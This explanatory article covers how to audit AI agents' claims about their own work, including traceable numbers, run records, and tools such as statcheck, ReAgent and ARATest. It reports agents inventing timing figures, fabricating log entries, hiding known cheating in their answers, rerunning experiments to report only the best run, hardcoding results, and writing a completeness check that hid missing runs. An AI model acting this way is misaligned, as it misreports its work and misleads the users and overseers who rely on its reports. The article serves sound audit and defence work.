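Harder tasks can produce much higher rates of false claims. In *why do models task game*, a post from August 2026, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a chart load in under 150 milliseconds. In one run, the timing script gave erratic readings, and the model wrote in its pull request that the script had measured less than 150 milliseconds, though it had no such measurement. When the researchers repeated the end of this run 100 times, the model invented timing figures in 38 of them. This rate applies to one difficult situation, which the researchers chose because the model had already misreported its result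 there.

### Why agents overstate their work

Transluce based its categories on an idea from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who in April 2026 described a tendency called apparent-success-seeking. He argues that when developers train models on tasks that are hard to check, a grader may reward work that looks finished even if it is not, so training strengthens whatever makes work look finished. He attributes most of the resulting behaviour to learned habits and motivated reasoning, and does not think the models are deliberately lying.

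The alternative is that agents make mistakes about their own work. They may misread a log or lose track of an unfinished part during a long session. The outdated test folder in the study by Mehtiyev and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. Agents ran a command like this one:

```bash
pytest tests/ifds | tail -5
```

The outdated command pointed `pytest` to a folder that no longer existed, so no tests ran. The command still returned a success code because it piped the output to `tail`, which shows the last lines, and the shell returns `tail`'s exit code. In 19 of 40 runs with this command, Claude Sonnet 5.5's first check of its repair tested nothing. The output showed that no tests had run, and the agents generally noticed and tried again. An agent that looked only at the success code could have reported a verified repair in good faith.

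Whether a model makes a simple mistake should not depend on whether anyone will check the work. *why do models task game* tested this with DeepSeek v4 Pro. In one run, the model met the time limit by spoiling the chart's appearance, after noting that the automatic test for this was switched off. When the researchers told it that the test was on, it stopped submitting the spoiled chart as finished. This is consistent with the model responding to weak checking.

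In the run with erratic timings, by contrast, the model submitted its work as finished in 73 of 96 repeats with the test off and in 55 of 57 with it on. It seems to have concluded that the chart would be fast enough on a quieter machine.

In the same post, the researchers also asked GPT-OSS-120B whether a task it had cheated on was complete and correct. Its reasoning acknowledged a problem in 92% of cases, but its answer did so in only 33%. Lack of ability is a poor explanation for that gap. Rogero cites more direct evidence about training, from an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 conflicting information about what the user and the grader wanted. The model increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed.

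Both explanations are probably right for some cases. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but rewards for looking successful could keep producing overstatement wherever the work is hard to grade.

### Reviewing the code without its comments

An auditor can remove the comments and docstrings before reading the code or giving it to an AI reviewer. Telling the reviewer to distrust them is a weaker precaution. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on comments with fabricated safety claims, in which separating unverifiable comments from the code worked better than instructions to ignore them. Greenblatt has also seen agents' write-ups persuade AI reviewers that unfinished work was complete.

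The lines below strip a Python file whose text is in `source`.

```python
tree = ast.parse(source)
kinds = (ast.Module, ast.ClassDef, ast.FunctionDef, ast.AsyncFunctionDef)
for node in ast.walk(tree):
    if isinstance(node, kinds) and ast.get_docstring(node) is not None:
        node.body[0] = ast.Pass()
print(ast.unparse(tree))
```

The syntax tree contains no comments, so they disappear in the first line. The loop replaces each docstring with `pass`, an instruction that does nothing, and the last line turns the tree back into code. This is what remains of `load_split`:

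```python
def load_split(path):
    pass
    data = pd.read_csv(path)
    return (data[:4000], data[4000:])
```

A reviewer who has to list the checks in this function will find none. But removing comments and docstrings leaves print statements and names in place, and a function name like `verify_no_overlap` can mislead a reviewer as much as a comment can.

Comments can also contain information that the code lacks. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) found that descriptions helped an agent only when they gave an intention or requirement that the code did not show. Without its docstring, nobody could tell that `load_split` was supposed to remove duplicates. The auditor should therefore first review the code without its comments and docstrings, list what it does, and then compare that list with the removed text.

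### A command and its output for every "verified"

When an agent claims to have made a check, the user can require it to name the command it ran and the file that holds the output. The auditor can search the whole project for words such as "verified", "confirmed" and "tests pass" to find statements to trace. The script below produces a suitable record for the claim about overlap.

```bash
set -o pipefail
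{ git rev-parse HEAD; sha256sum messages.csv; } > overlap.log
python check_overlap.py messages.csv 2>&1 | tee -a overlap.log
echo "exit status: $?" >> overlap.log
```

Without the first line, the shell would report the success of `tee` even if the check failed, just as it reported the success of `tail` for the missing test folder. The second line saves the ID of the last commit and a fingerprint of the data file. The third runs the check, shows its output and adds it to the log. The last records whether the check succeeded.

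The output should include counts, such as "compared 4,000 training and 1,000 test messages, found 0 in both", because a bare "OK" could come from a check that compared two empty lists. The auditor also has to read `check_overlap.py` or try it on data with a planted overlap, since a saved log shows only that the command ran.

An agent that can edit a log can also fabricate entries in it. In a number-guessing task in *why do models task game*, researchers told GPT-OSS-120B that a grader would review its log of guesses. The model cheated in 45 of 94 runs and fabricated log entries in 26 of those. A separate system should therefore run the command for a check and store the output where the agent cannot change it, or the auditor should run the command again.

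If there is no record of the check, the docstring should read "not checked". It should also read "not checked" if the data file no longer matches the fingerprint in the log, until somebody repeats the check on the new file.

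## Numbers in a report that come from the wrong run

A report can contain a false result even when every experiment ran properly, because somebody has to copy the numbers from the result files into the text. Suppose a team trains method A five times with different random seeds and compares it with a simple keyword filter. The result file looks like this:

```json
{"method_a": {"runs": [0.870, 0.840, 0.850, 0.830, 0.840],
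              "mean_accuracy": 0.846, "std": 0.015},
 "keyword_filter": {"mean_accuracy": 0.792, "std": 0.011}}
```

An agent drafting the report could give the first run's score, 87.0%, as method A's average. It could mistake 0.015, the standard deviation of the five scores, for method A's error rate. It could also print the keyword filter's 79.2% in method A's row. A reader who searches the file for any of these numbers will find it.

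A misattributed number is a real value reported for the wrong experiment, measure or run. A team can usually correct it from files it already has, but has to run an experiment to replace a fabricated number, such as a typed-in result, that was never measured.

### Reporting only the best run

In selective reporting, the number does come from the method and measure that the report names, but the author repeated the experiment many times and reported only the best result.

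*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes attempts by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Each agent had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper by human researchers. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a high score by luck. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report left them out.

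Chance alone can produce a convincing gain this way. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, like method A's, the best of ten runs will average about 2.3 points above the mean. An auditor who traces such a score to its run will find that it matches, so the auditor has to count all the runs to discover the selection.

On a generous assessment, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's improvement. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye counted only the legitimate part of the method and allowed for its slower training.

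### Into the Unknown

Most of the evidence on misattribution comes from one benchmark. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 15 open research problems from ten scientists, most of them at US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed a follow-up to one of their own papers and listed the conditions it had to meet. Nine agents each attempted every problem, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, code and logs.

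An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times. Its integrity checks included whether the numbers reported in the paper could be traced to the logs. The agents knew these requirements in advance, but only 21 of the 135 submissions met all of them: 11 by GPT-6 Astra itself, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5. None of those 21 also met all the scientists' other conditions.

Of the 114 submissions that failed on integrity, 90 had a paper that did not match the code, 85 reported numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented hardcoded results as computed ones. These counts overlap because many submissions had several faults.

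The pass mark is strict, since a submission failed if it missed any one of about 18 integrity criteria. If a judge wrongly failed sound papers on 2% of criteria, with independent errors, it would reject about 30% of sound papers (1 − 0.98¹⁸). If the pass mark had been 90% of the criteria, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21, still all from the same three agents.

### What the failures consisted of

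In October 2026, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, re-analysed all 540 of the judge's gradings, criterion by criterion.

| Subject of the criterion | Share failed |
|---|---|
| Whether the paper matches the code | 52% |
| Whether reported numbers trace to recorded results | 38% |
| Whether the paper discloses what the agent held fixed | 32% |
| Whether the agent kept to the method it had stated in advance | 27% |
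| Whether the agent ran what the paper claims | 26% |
| Honest treatment of baselines | 8% |
| Selective reporting | 5% |
| Hardcoded values | 1% |

Many mismatches were small. One paper reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten seeds when the agent had run nine. The low rates at the bottom of the table may partly reflect what the judge could see, since selective reporting is easy to miss in a finished paper. Both agents in Owen and Bye's main test reported selectively.

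Alfaqeeh and colleagues also took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each by hand. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they could trace 158 to the right result and found no proper support for 53. For 47 of those 53, the value was in the agent's files but belonged to something else. That is 89%, or 81% after weighting to correct for the way they had chosen the sample. These are some of the cases:

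| What the paper reported | Where the value came from |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different run |
| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline's run |
| An average error over three seeds | One seed's result |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum operations | A log line giving a time of 1.57 seconds |

Of the six numbers with no source in the files, some were quoted from earlier papers and others may have been calculations that the agent never saved, so they were not necessarily invented.

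The 81% is weaker evidence against fabrication than it seems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers, and about 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files. An invented number would therefore usually match something too, and could be counted as misattributed. The 1.57 in the last row of the table may match only by coincidence. The baseline's fidelity and the single seed's result are more convincing, because each stored value is obviously connected to the one the paper should have reported.

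### A program that looks for the right source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a claim-to-evidence checker, a program that traces numbers without a language model. It extracts from the paper every number with a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, and keeps those with at least two significant digits. It also saves the words around each number, or the row label, column heading and caption if the number is in a table.

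The program then collects the values in the result files and logs, along with the names they are stored under, such as `method_a` and `mean_accuracy`. It ignores the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number written there is not evidence that an experiment produced it.

A reported value v with d decimal places matches a stored value u if u rounds to v:

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ.

For percentages, the program also tries 100u, so that 8.04% matches a stored 0.0804.

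Next, it scores how well the names fit the text. Let C be the set of words around the reported number and E the set of words in the stored value's names, including the file name. The score is

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

where |C ∩ E| is the number of words that the two sets share and |C ∪ E| is the number of different words in both together.

Suppose a report contains the line "Mean accuracy of method A on new messages: 0.846". Without the filler words, C contains six words: mean, accuracy, method, A, new and messages. If the value is in `results.json`, E contains results, method, A, mean and accuracy. C and E share four words and contain seven different words between them, so s = 4 / (√7 × √6) ≈ 0.62. If several stored values match, the program keeps the highest score, S. It leaves out large blocks of raw data at this stage.

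A big project holds so many numbers that a good score can arise by chance. The program therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, wrong values made by raising or lowering the reported one by 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units in its last decimal place. It then calculates

p = (1 + number of decoys that score S or higher) / 11.

The program certifies a number if S is at least 0.12 and p is at most 0.1. The reported value has to score higher than all ten decoys, because p is 1/11 (about 0.09) if no decoy scores as high and 2/11 (about 0.18) if one does.

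In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two stored values matched, and the better match was 0.87487, stored as `half_chain_entropy_bits`. It differed from the reported number by 0.00003, within the permitted 0.00005. This match scored 0.38, higher than any of the decoys, which ranged from 0.8739 to 0.8759. The program certified the number, and the human annotators had also traced it to that result.

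Another paper reported 0.1000 as an encoder's result. A simple search would have accepted this number because it matched 24 stored values. But the best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, and the program did not certify the number. The annotators had labelled it as coming from the wrong source.

The threshold of 0.12 is low enough for similar names to cause mistakes. Suppose the report gave the keyword filter's 0.792 as method A's mean accuracy. The words "mean" and "accuracy" would still match, giving a score of 0.27, and no decoy would match anything in such a small file, so the program would certify the wrong number.

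### How well it works

A check that searched only for the value accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. The checker certified 85 of the 211 hand-labelled numbers, and 78 of those 85 were traceable (92%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 97%). Alfaqeeh and colleagues fixed the thresholds before labelling any numbers, so they could not have tuned them to the labels. The sample overrepresented certified numbers. After weighting to correct for this, the checker certified only about 23% of the numbers in the papers.

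The word score alone was also right on 92% of the hand-labelled numbers, but it accepted 18.9% of the deliberately altered values. Adding the decoy test cut this to 1.3%, so the decoys matter most if an agent has invented numbers.

Two members of the research team labelled the numbers without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers that both examined, but only after the first annotator had revised four labels that conflicted with the written rules.

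The researchers also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. The table covers the 129 numbers they had not used for tuning, 94 of which were traceable.

| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of the 94 found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| AI verifier | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 | 54% |
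| AI verifier and checker both accept | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The AI verifier found far more of the traceable numbers than the checker did, and it was right just as often when it accepted a number. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, all of them misattributed, while the checker accepted 7. An auditor can accept the numbers that both accept and use the AI's other verdicts to decide what to examine first.

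### Why "not certified" does not mean false

The checker did not certify 126 of the hand-labelled numbers, but 80 of those were traceable, so an auditor who reported all 126 as errors would have been wrong about most of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases it had found the right entry, but the score was just too low, typically because one sentence reported several numbers. In 6, the decoys matched equally well because the files held many similar results. In the other 18, another entry scored higher, most often a log line or an entry with a vague name.

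Other correct numbers don't appear in any file because they were calculated from numbers that do. For example, if a report says that method A beats the keyword filter by 5.4 points, the files may contain the two scores, 0.846 and 0.792, but not the difference. The auditor has to repeat the subtraction to check it.

An auditor tracing a number by hand should start from the report's description of it. The auditor can use the method, data and measure in that description to find the matching entry, then compare the values. Searching for the value first is unreliable because the same value can appear in an unrelated entry by coincidence.

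The share of certified numbers can also show differences between agents that a judge misses. Across 99 submissions, the checker certified an average of 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% of each other agent's. It certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's, although the judge had rated Opus 5.5's integrity about as highly as Sol's. For each paper, the judge applied only two or three criteria about traceable numbers, so it may have examined little beyond the headline results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Opus 5.5's numbers to test it.

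### A second judge

An integrity verdict also depends on the grader. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same instructions and criteria. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. Opus 5.5 passed seven papers that GPT-6 Astra had failed and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

If the two judges were equally strict, their eight disagreements would split at least this unevenly by chance about 7% of the time. The individual criteria give stronger evidence that Opus 5.5 was more lenient. It marked 5.4 percentage points fewer of them as failed per paper, a statistically significant difference. Neither 6 nor 12 out of 30 estimates the pass rate for the whole benchmark, because the researchers deliberately included papers that had passed the first time.

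Both judges gave OpenAI's agents the best results, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight agents. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's agents came first only because an OpenAI model was judging. Opus 5.5 was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The judges also ran in different software, which may explain some of the disagreement.

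Nobody has settled which judge was right in the disputed cases. Lee and colleagues compared GPT-6 Astra's gradings with the scientists' own criticisms, and the two agreed on all 41 judgments about whether a paper had met its research goal. The agreement is reassuring about the scientific criteria, but it does not test the integrity verdicts.

Grading the same submission again can also change the result. Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same integrity verdict all four times for 86.5% of the submissions, and Opus 5.5 for 69.2%. Anyone who publishes a benchmark pass rate should therefore name the judge and state how many times it graded each submission.

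### statcheck

Psychologists had an automatic check of reported numbers long before agents wrote papers. *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) introduced statcheck, which needs only the text of a paper. A typical result in psychology reads "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05". The test statistic is 2.0, the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, are 28, and p is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect. Statcheck recalculates p from the test statistic and degrees of freedom, and flags the result if the recalculated p doesn't match the reported one.

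Like the claim-to-evidence checker, statcheck allows for rounding. It does not flag "p < .05" in this example, even though the p recalculated from the reported test statistic of 2.0 is 0.055, because the 2.0 could be a rounded 2.05, for which p is 0.0498.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on more than 250,000 results. Half of the papers had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant.

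When statcheck finds that a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and its p-value are inconsistent, it cannot show which of the three is wrong. It also cannot detect a complete result from the wrong run, because the three numbers would still agree with each other. An auditor needs the result files to detect that error.

A flag from statcheck also does not prove an error. For example, statcheck does not recognise p-values that researchers have properly adjusted for running several tests. In a 2017 postscript to *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (2016), Schmidt calculated from the developers' own data that only 60% of statcheck's flags were correct and that it flagged about 52% of the truly inconsistent results.

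A fallible check can still be useful if authors can respond to it before publication. *Implementing statcheck during peer review is related to a steep decline* covers more than 7,000 articles and links the use of statcheck at two journals to a steep fall in inconsistencies. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the journals may have contributed to the fall.

### Run records

A team can make misattribution less likely by storing a description with every result. The script below does this for method A.

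```python
def git(*args):
    return subprocess.check_output(["git", *args], text=True).strip()

if git("status", "--porcelain"):
    raise RuntimeError("commit all changes before the run")
commit = git("rev-parse", "HEAD")
scores = [run_method_a(seed) for seed in range(5)]
record = {"method": "method_a", "data": "new_messages",
          "metric": "accuracy", "statistic": "mean", "runs": len(scores),
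          "value": mean(scores), "commit": commit, "command": sys.argv}
```

The script stops if the code has uncommitted changes, since the commit ID would then point to different code. It saves the ID before the run starts, in case an agent commits something new during a long experiment. The record includes the script's name and options, and the fact that the value is a mean of five runs. The team should keep the result files in a folder that version control ignores, or each new result will block the next run.

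A second script can then put the numbers into the text. In the code below, `records` is the list of all saved records.

```python
def value(**wanted):
    found = [r for r in records if all(r[k] == v for k, v in wanted.items())]
    if len(found) != 1:
        raise ValueError(f"{len(found)} records match {wanted}")
    return found[0]["value"]

a = value(method="method_a", data="new_messages",
          metric="accuracy", statistic="mean")
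print(f"Method A averages {a:.1%} on new messages.")
```

The function returns the value only if exactly one record fits the description. Here it prints 84.6%. If the team repeats the experiment, two records will match, and the script will stop until somebody specifies which run the report should use.

An author can still ask for the wrong record, such as by writing `keyword_filter` in the line for method A, but an auditor can see that mistake by reading the line, without searching the result files.

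Alfaqeeh and colleagues expect that inserting values from result files would remove most of the misattribution they found, but they did not test this. Agents in the benchmark already used named placeholders for many numbers in their papers. A placeholder helps only if a script fills it from the right record, because an agent that types in the value can make the same copying error.

The team also has to record every run, including failed and discarded ones, and state the number of runs in the report to expose selective reporting. Into the Unknown required such records, including a plan written before the evaluation and a log for each seed, but the required files or records were inadequate in 128 of 135 submissions.

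A completeness check should take its list of expected runs from the original plan. Lee and colleagues describe a project in which Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch script. It then wrote a completeness check that took its list from the same script. The check reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and Fable 5 relied on it in later reviews while the four experiments were still missing.

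## Comparing a paper's claims with its code, by reading and by running

Even when every number in a paper comes from the right run, the paper can describe a different method from the one that ran. Suppose a paper explains that method A combines the meaning of a message with a count of complaint words such as "refund", and that it averages 84.6% on new messages. The project's repository, the folder that holds its code and files, contains this function:

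```python
def predict(message):
    meaning = embed(message)
    complaint_words = count_complaint_words(message)
    return classifier(meaning)
```

The second line turns the message into numbers that represent its meaning, and the third counts the complaint words. The last line passes only `meaning` to the classifier, so the count never affects the answer. Rerunning the experiment will give 84.6% again, but that result is for a simpler method than the one in the paper.

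A static audit, which compares the claims with the code by reading it, can find the unused count. A dynamic audit reruns the code and compares its output with the claims. An auditor needs a dynamic audit when the code fits the description but now produces 81%, perhaps because an agent edited it after the reported run. An agent that reproduced a result and one that merely wrote plausible code can leave behind identical repositories, as Ding and colleagues point out, so only evidence from a run can tell the two agents apart.

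### How ReAgent audits a repository

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, describe ReAgent, an auditing program that combines the two. It begins by turning each claim in the paper into a structured record. For method A, the record might look like this:

```json
{"type": "result", "location": "section 4, table 1",
 "components": ["message meaning", "complaint-word count"],
 "data": "new_messages", "metric": "accuracy",
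 "settings": {"seeds": 5}, "reported": 0.846}
```

ReAgent then looks for the code that should support each record. It first reads the project's introduction, configuration files and main scripts to find out how the experiment runs, and then reads the code that implements the method and calculates the metric. It links each component, dataset and setting in the record to its place in the code, and flags anything missing or contradictory.

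For a claim that needs a run, ReAgent writes an executable target, which lists the required files, the expected output and the evidence to collect. One agent plans the run and another carries it out. The second agent may correct a file path or repair the software environment, but it may not change the method, because the run would then test the auditor's code. *FactReview* (2026) describes a similar tool that allows at most three rounds of repairs and records every change to the files. That tool accepts a run as evidence only if its dataset, metric and settings match the claim's, so it rejects a quick run that uses one seed instead of five.

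ReAgent reports one of four outcomes for each claim. A claim is matched if the run gives the reported result, and mismatched if it gives a different one. It is blocked if a necessary file is missing or unusable, and not reproduced if ReAgent fails to obtain the result for other reasons.

One repository shows why "blocked" needs its own category. Its report gave an image quality score of 32.24. The file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so the stage that generates the images failed. ReAgent could run only the last stage, and got 30.66. Because the procedure was incomplete, the lower score was not evidence against the reported one.

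"Not reproduced" is also weak evidence against a paper, because agents often fail to reproduce sound results. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) had four agents each try to reproduce one central result per paper from 100 machine learning papers. The best agent reproduced only 14 (41%) of the 34 results whose code, data and trained models were all public. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their computing allowance, so most stopped long before running out. Stronger models would probably do better.

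### What the audit found

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on repositories from AutoSOTA, a system of agents that modifies a published AI paper's code to get a better score. They first established the right verdicts with an audit in which three Claude models suggested possible problems and three of the researchers checked them. Of the 96 repositories they could audit, 28 had at least one static inconsistency, and some had several.

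| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Main steps of the code differ from the description | 10 |
| Test data or labels influenced training or tuning | 7 |
| Settings in the report are absent from the code or fixed at arbitrary values | 4 |
| A described component is missing | 4 |
| A component exists but has no effect on the run | 1 |
| Hardcoded results | 1 |
| Invented or substituted dataset | 0 |
| Other problems, such as missing dependencies | 6 |

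In one repository, the report attributed the lower error in its treatment-effect estimates to a new input, each person's estimated chance of receiving the treatment. The code ran, but it used a different technique.

AutoSOTA's rules may explain why only one result was hardcoded. In *AutoSOTA*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) forbid the agents to hardcode outputs or change the evaluation scripts, and report that this happened more often than they expected in early experiments. An agent without these rules might hardcode results more often. But the rules also forbid training on test data, and leakage was still the second most common problem.

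The dynamic part of the audit found that 33 repositories reproduced their reported numbers. Combining the published counts gives this table:

| | Numbers reproduced | Numbers not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| No static inconsistency | 25 | 43 |
| Static inconsistency | 8 | 20 |

Of the 33 repositories that reproduced their numbers, eight (24%) had a static inconsistency, compared with 29% of all 96. Reproducing the numbers was therefore almost no evidence that the code did what the report described. A rerun alone would have missed all eight inconsistent repositories, but ReAgent's static part caught seven of them.

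Some of the 63 repositories in the right-hand column had blocked runs, so the column does not show that 63 results were false. ReAgent completed a run for 73 repositories, but at least 40 of them did not reproduce the reported numbers.

The rates vary widely between research systems. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) reran the code and compared it with the method description for 75 papers, 15 from each of five systems. The lowest pass rate for any system on the score check was 42%. The description matched the code in 20% to 80% of each system's papers for four of the systems, and in 14 out of 15 for ScientistOne, which the researchers had built to meet the standard they were testing.

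### The repositories left out

AutoSOTA had released 188 repositories, and Shen and colleagues excluded 92 of them. Three had no report, 10 had no code, and 79 lacked a dataset or trained model that the audit needed. The researchers classified these as unverifiable, which is fairer than calling them inconsistent, but the 29% rate of static inconsistency (28 of 96) therefore applies only to the remaining repositories. The rate for all 188 would be 15% if none of the excluded repositories had a static inconsistency and 64% if all of them did.

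The exclusions could bias the rate in either direction. Some datasets may be missing only because their owners restrict access, while other gaps may come from carelessness that also affected the code.

AutoSOTA had selected its papers before this audit. For the 125 papers in their own evaluation, Li and colleagues required public code that they could run and an experiment that took no more than four GPU hours. The agents therefore started from working code that somebody else had published. An agent that writes a whole project has more chances to depart from its description, so it could well do so at a higher rate.

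### What the accuracy figures mean for a user

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with OpenAI's Codex and with Static-Audit, a method they adapted from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025). All three used GPT-5.4. For static inconsistencies, they report accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were right) and recall (the share of inconsistent repositories that the method caught). A user also needs the number of false alarms, which can be calculated from those two figures.

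ReAgent's recall was 82.14%, so it caught 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories. Its accuracy was 78.13%, or 75 correct verdicts out of 96. Subtracting the 23 leaves 52 correct verdicts on the 68 consistent repositories, so the other 16 were false alarms. The same calculation gives the other rows.

| Method | Accuracy | Caught, of 28 | False alarms, of 68 | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
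| Static-Audit | 31% | 28 | 66 | 30% |
| Codex | 42% | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| ReAgent | 78% | 23 | 16 | 59% |
| Passing every repository | 71% | 0 | 0 | – |

Static-Audit's perfect recall means little because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. A repository flagged by Codex was no more likely to be inconsistent than one picked at random, and 29% of all the repositories were inconsistent. Of the 39 repositories ReAgent flagged, 59% were inconsistent, compared with 9% (5 of 57) of those it passed. A user who read only the repositories ReAgent flagged would find 23 of the 28 inconsistent ones.

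Passing every repository is like always answering "not a complaint": it scores far above Codex on accuracy without finding a single problem.

The comparison puts Static-Audit at a disadvantage because its original version looked for different faults. The correct verdicts are also uncertain. If ReAgent found a real problem that the researchers and the Claude models had missed, that finding counted as a false alarm.

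In the dynamic part, ReAgent correctly judged whether the numbers reproduced for 91% of the repositories, and Codex did so for 79%. In one case, Codex ran a simplified version of an experiment to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the reported improvement. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got the reported score.

### What logs and code add to the paper

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah set out to find faults that may not be visible in a finished paper. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that take a project from a question to a written paper. They invented a task, classifying sequences of coloured shapes by a secret rule, so that the systems could not have seen the answers in training.

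| Failure type | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Pick 4 of 20 datasets without knowing their difficulty | With earlier best scores visible, The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group, against 18% without them |
| Data leakage | Flip 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits an honest score to about 80% or 70% | Neither system looked at the test data during training |
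| Misuse of metrics | Offer two equally valid metrics and lower the score on one | No selective reporting, but the choice depended on which metric came first in the instructions |
| Selection after seeing the test results | Reverse the test scores of five candidate experiments and leave their other scores alone | The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores 49% of the time, up from 0% |

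The leakage test also showed that The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had generated. It exceeded the limit in five of its 20 runs after doing this, three times with a perfect score, and its papers sometimes omitted the replacement.

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, detected the four failures. For each type, it judged 200 projects, half of which had the fault. With only the paper, it caught 47% of the faulty projects and flagged 44% of the sound ones, close to guessing. With the logs and code as well, it caught 78% and flagged 30%. For selection after seeing the test results, the share it caught rose from 32% to 67%. When a paper reports only the winning experiment, the others still appear in the log.

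These results come from a balanced set, and when faults are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, this auditor would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 sound projects, so only 22% of its flags would be right. Luo and colleagues also inserted some of the faults by hand, especially leakage and misuse of metrics, and natural faults may be harder to spot. The model is now old, but a newer one given only the paper would still lack the information missing from it.

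### Mismatches that AI readers miss

The auditor in that study raised many false alarms. By contrast, when *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tested 22 models on listing the differences between a paper and its code, the models missed many of them. The 635 test cases include 92 real mismatches, taken from problem reports on code-sharing sites and from published attempts to reproduce papers. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering the code of real projects.

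In one real case, the paper's formula used two quantities that could take any value, while the code forced both to lie between 0 and 1. The best models found only 46.7% of the real mismatches, and recall fell as the paper and code got longer.

The easiest discrepancies to find were steps that the paper describes but the code lacks, and the hardest were important steps in the code that the paper leaves out. A reader who checks each sentence of the paper against the code has no reason to look for, say, an unmentioned line that discards messages shorter than five words. An auditor should therefore also list what the code does and look for each step in the paper.

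The models were usually right when they reported a mismatch. For 20 papers, Baumgärtner and Gurevych checked the reports of three models by hand and combined the confirmed ones with the known cases, which gave 129 mismatches. GPT-5's reports were correct 88% of the time, and it found 51% of the 129 mismatches. It probably found a smaller share of all the mismatches in these papers, because the 129 exclude any that nobody had found.

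Baumgärtner and Gurevych consider missed mismatches more harmful than false alarms. A person can check a false alarm and dismiss it, but the tool's output gives them nothing to check when it misses a mismatch. Newer models may miss fewer, but an auditor should not take an empty list of mismatches to mean that the code matches the paper unless the tool's recall is known to be high.

### Turning a claim into a test

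AI judges can also give different verdicts on the same evidence. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) limits this problem with a library called ARATest. A model translates a claim into a precise declaration, and ordinary code then decides whether the claim holds. The declaration fixes which quantities to compare, which cases the claim covers and how much rounding to allow. For example, if a claim covers four named datasets, a contrary result on a fifth does not violate it.

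One published paper stated that a method called APT trained a language model 8.4 times faster than an alternative. Its own table gave training times of 592.1 and 5,128.3. The check comes down to a few lines:

```python
low = (5128.3 - 0.05) / (592.1 + 0.05)
high = (5128.3 + 0.05) / (592.1 - 0.05)
if low > 8.45 or high < 8.35:
    print(f"violated: the ratio is between {low:.3f} and {high:.3f}")
```

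The table rounds the times to one decimal place, so each true value may differ from the one shown by up to 0.05. The first two lines calculate the smallest and largest ratios this allows, and the third compares them with the range that rounds to 8.4. The code prints "violated: the ratio is between 8.660 and 8.662". The paper's authors confirmed the error. A reader could easily miss it because the table doesn't list the ratio.

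ARATest has three possible verdicts: holds, violated and inconclusive. He et al. applied it to 243 claims from 33 research projects. Only 54 claims could be translated faithfully and linked to evidence. Of these, 32 held, 8 were violated and 14 were inconclusive, often because the printed numbers had too few decimals. Most of the other 189 needed a different method, such as a mathematical proof.

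Two of the eight violations were numerical errors in published papers, and two were smaller mismatches in the original sources. The other four came from the structured files that an AI tool had prepared from those sources. In one case, the tool had swapped two column headings. An auditor should check the original paper before attributing a violation to it.

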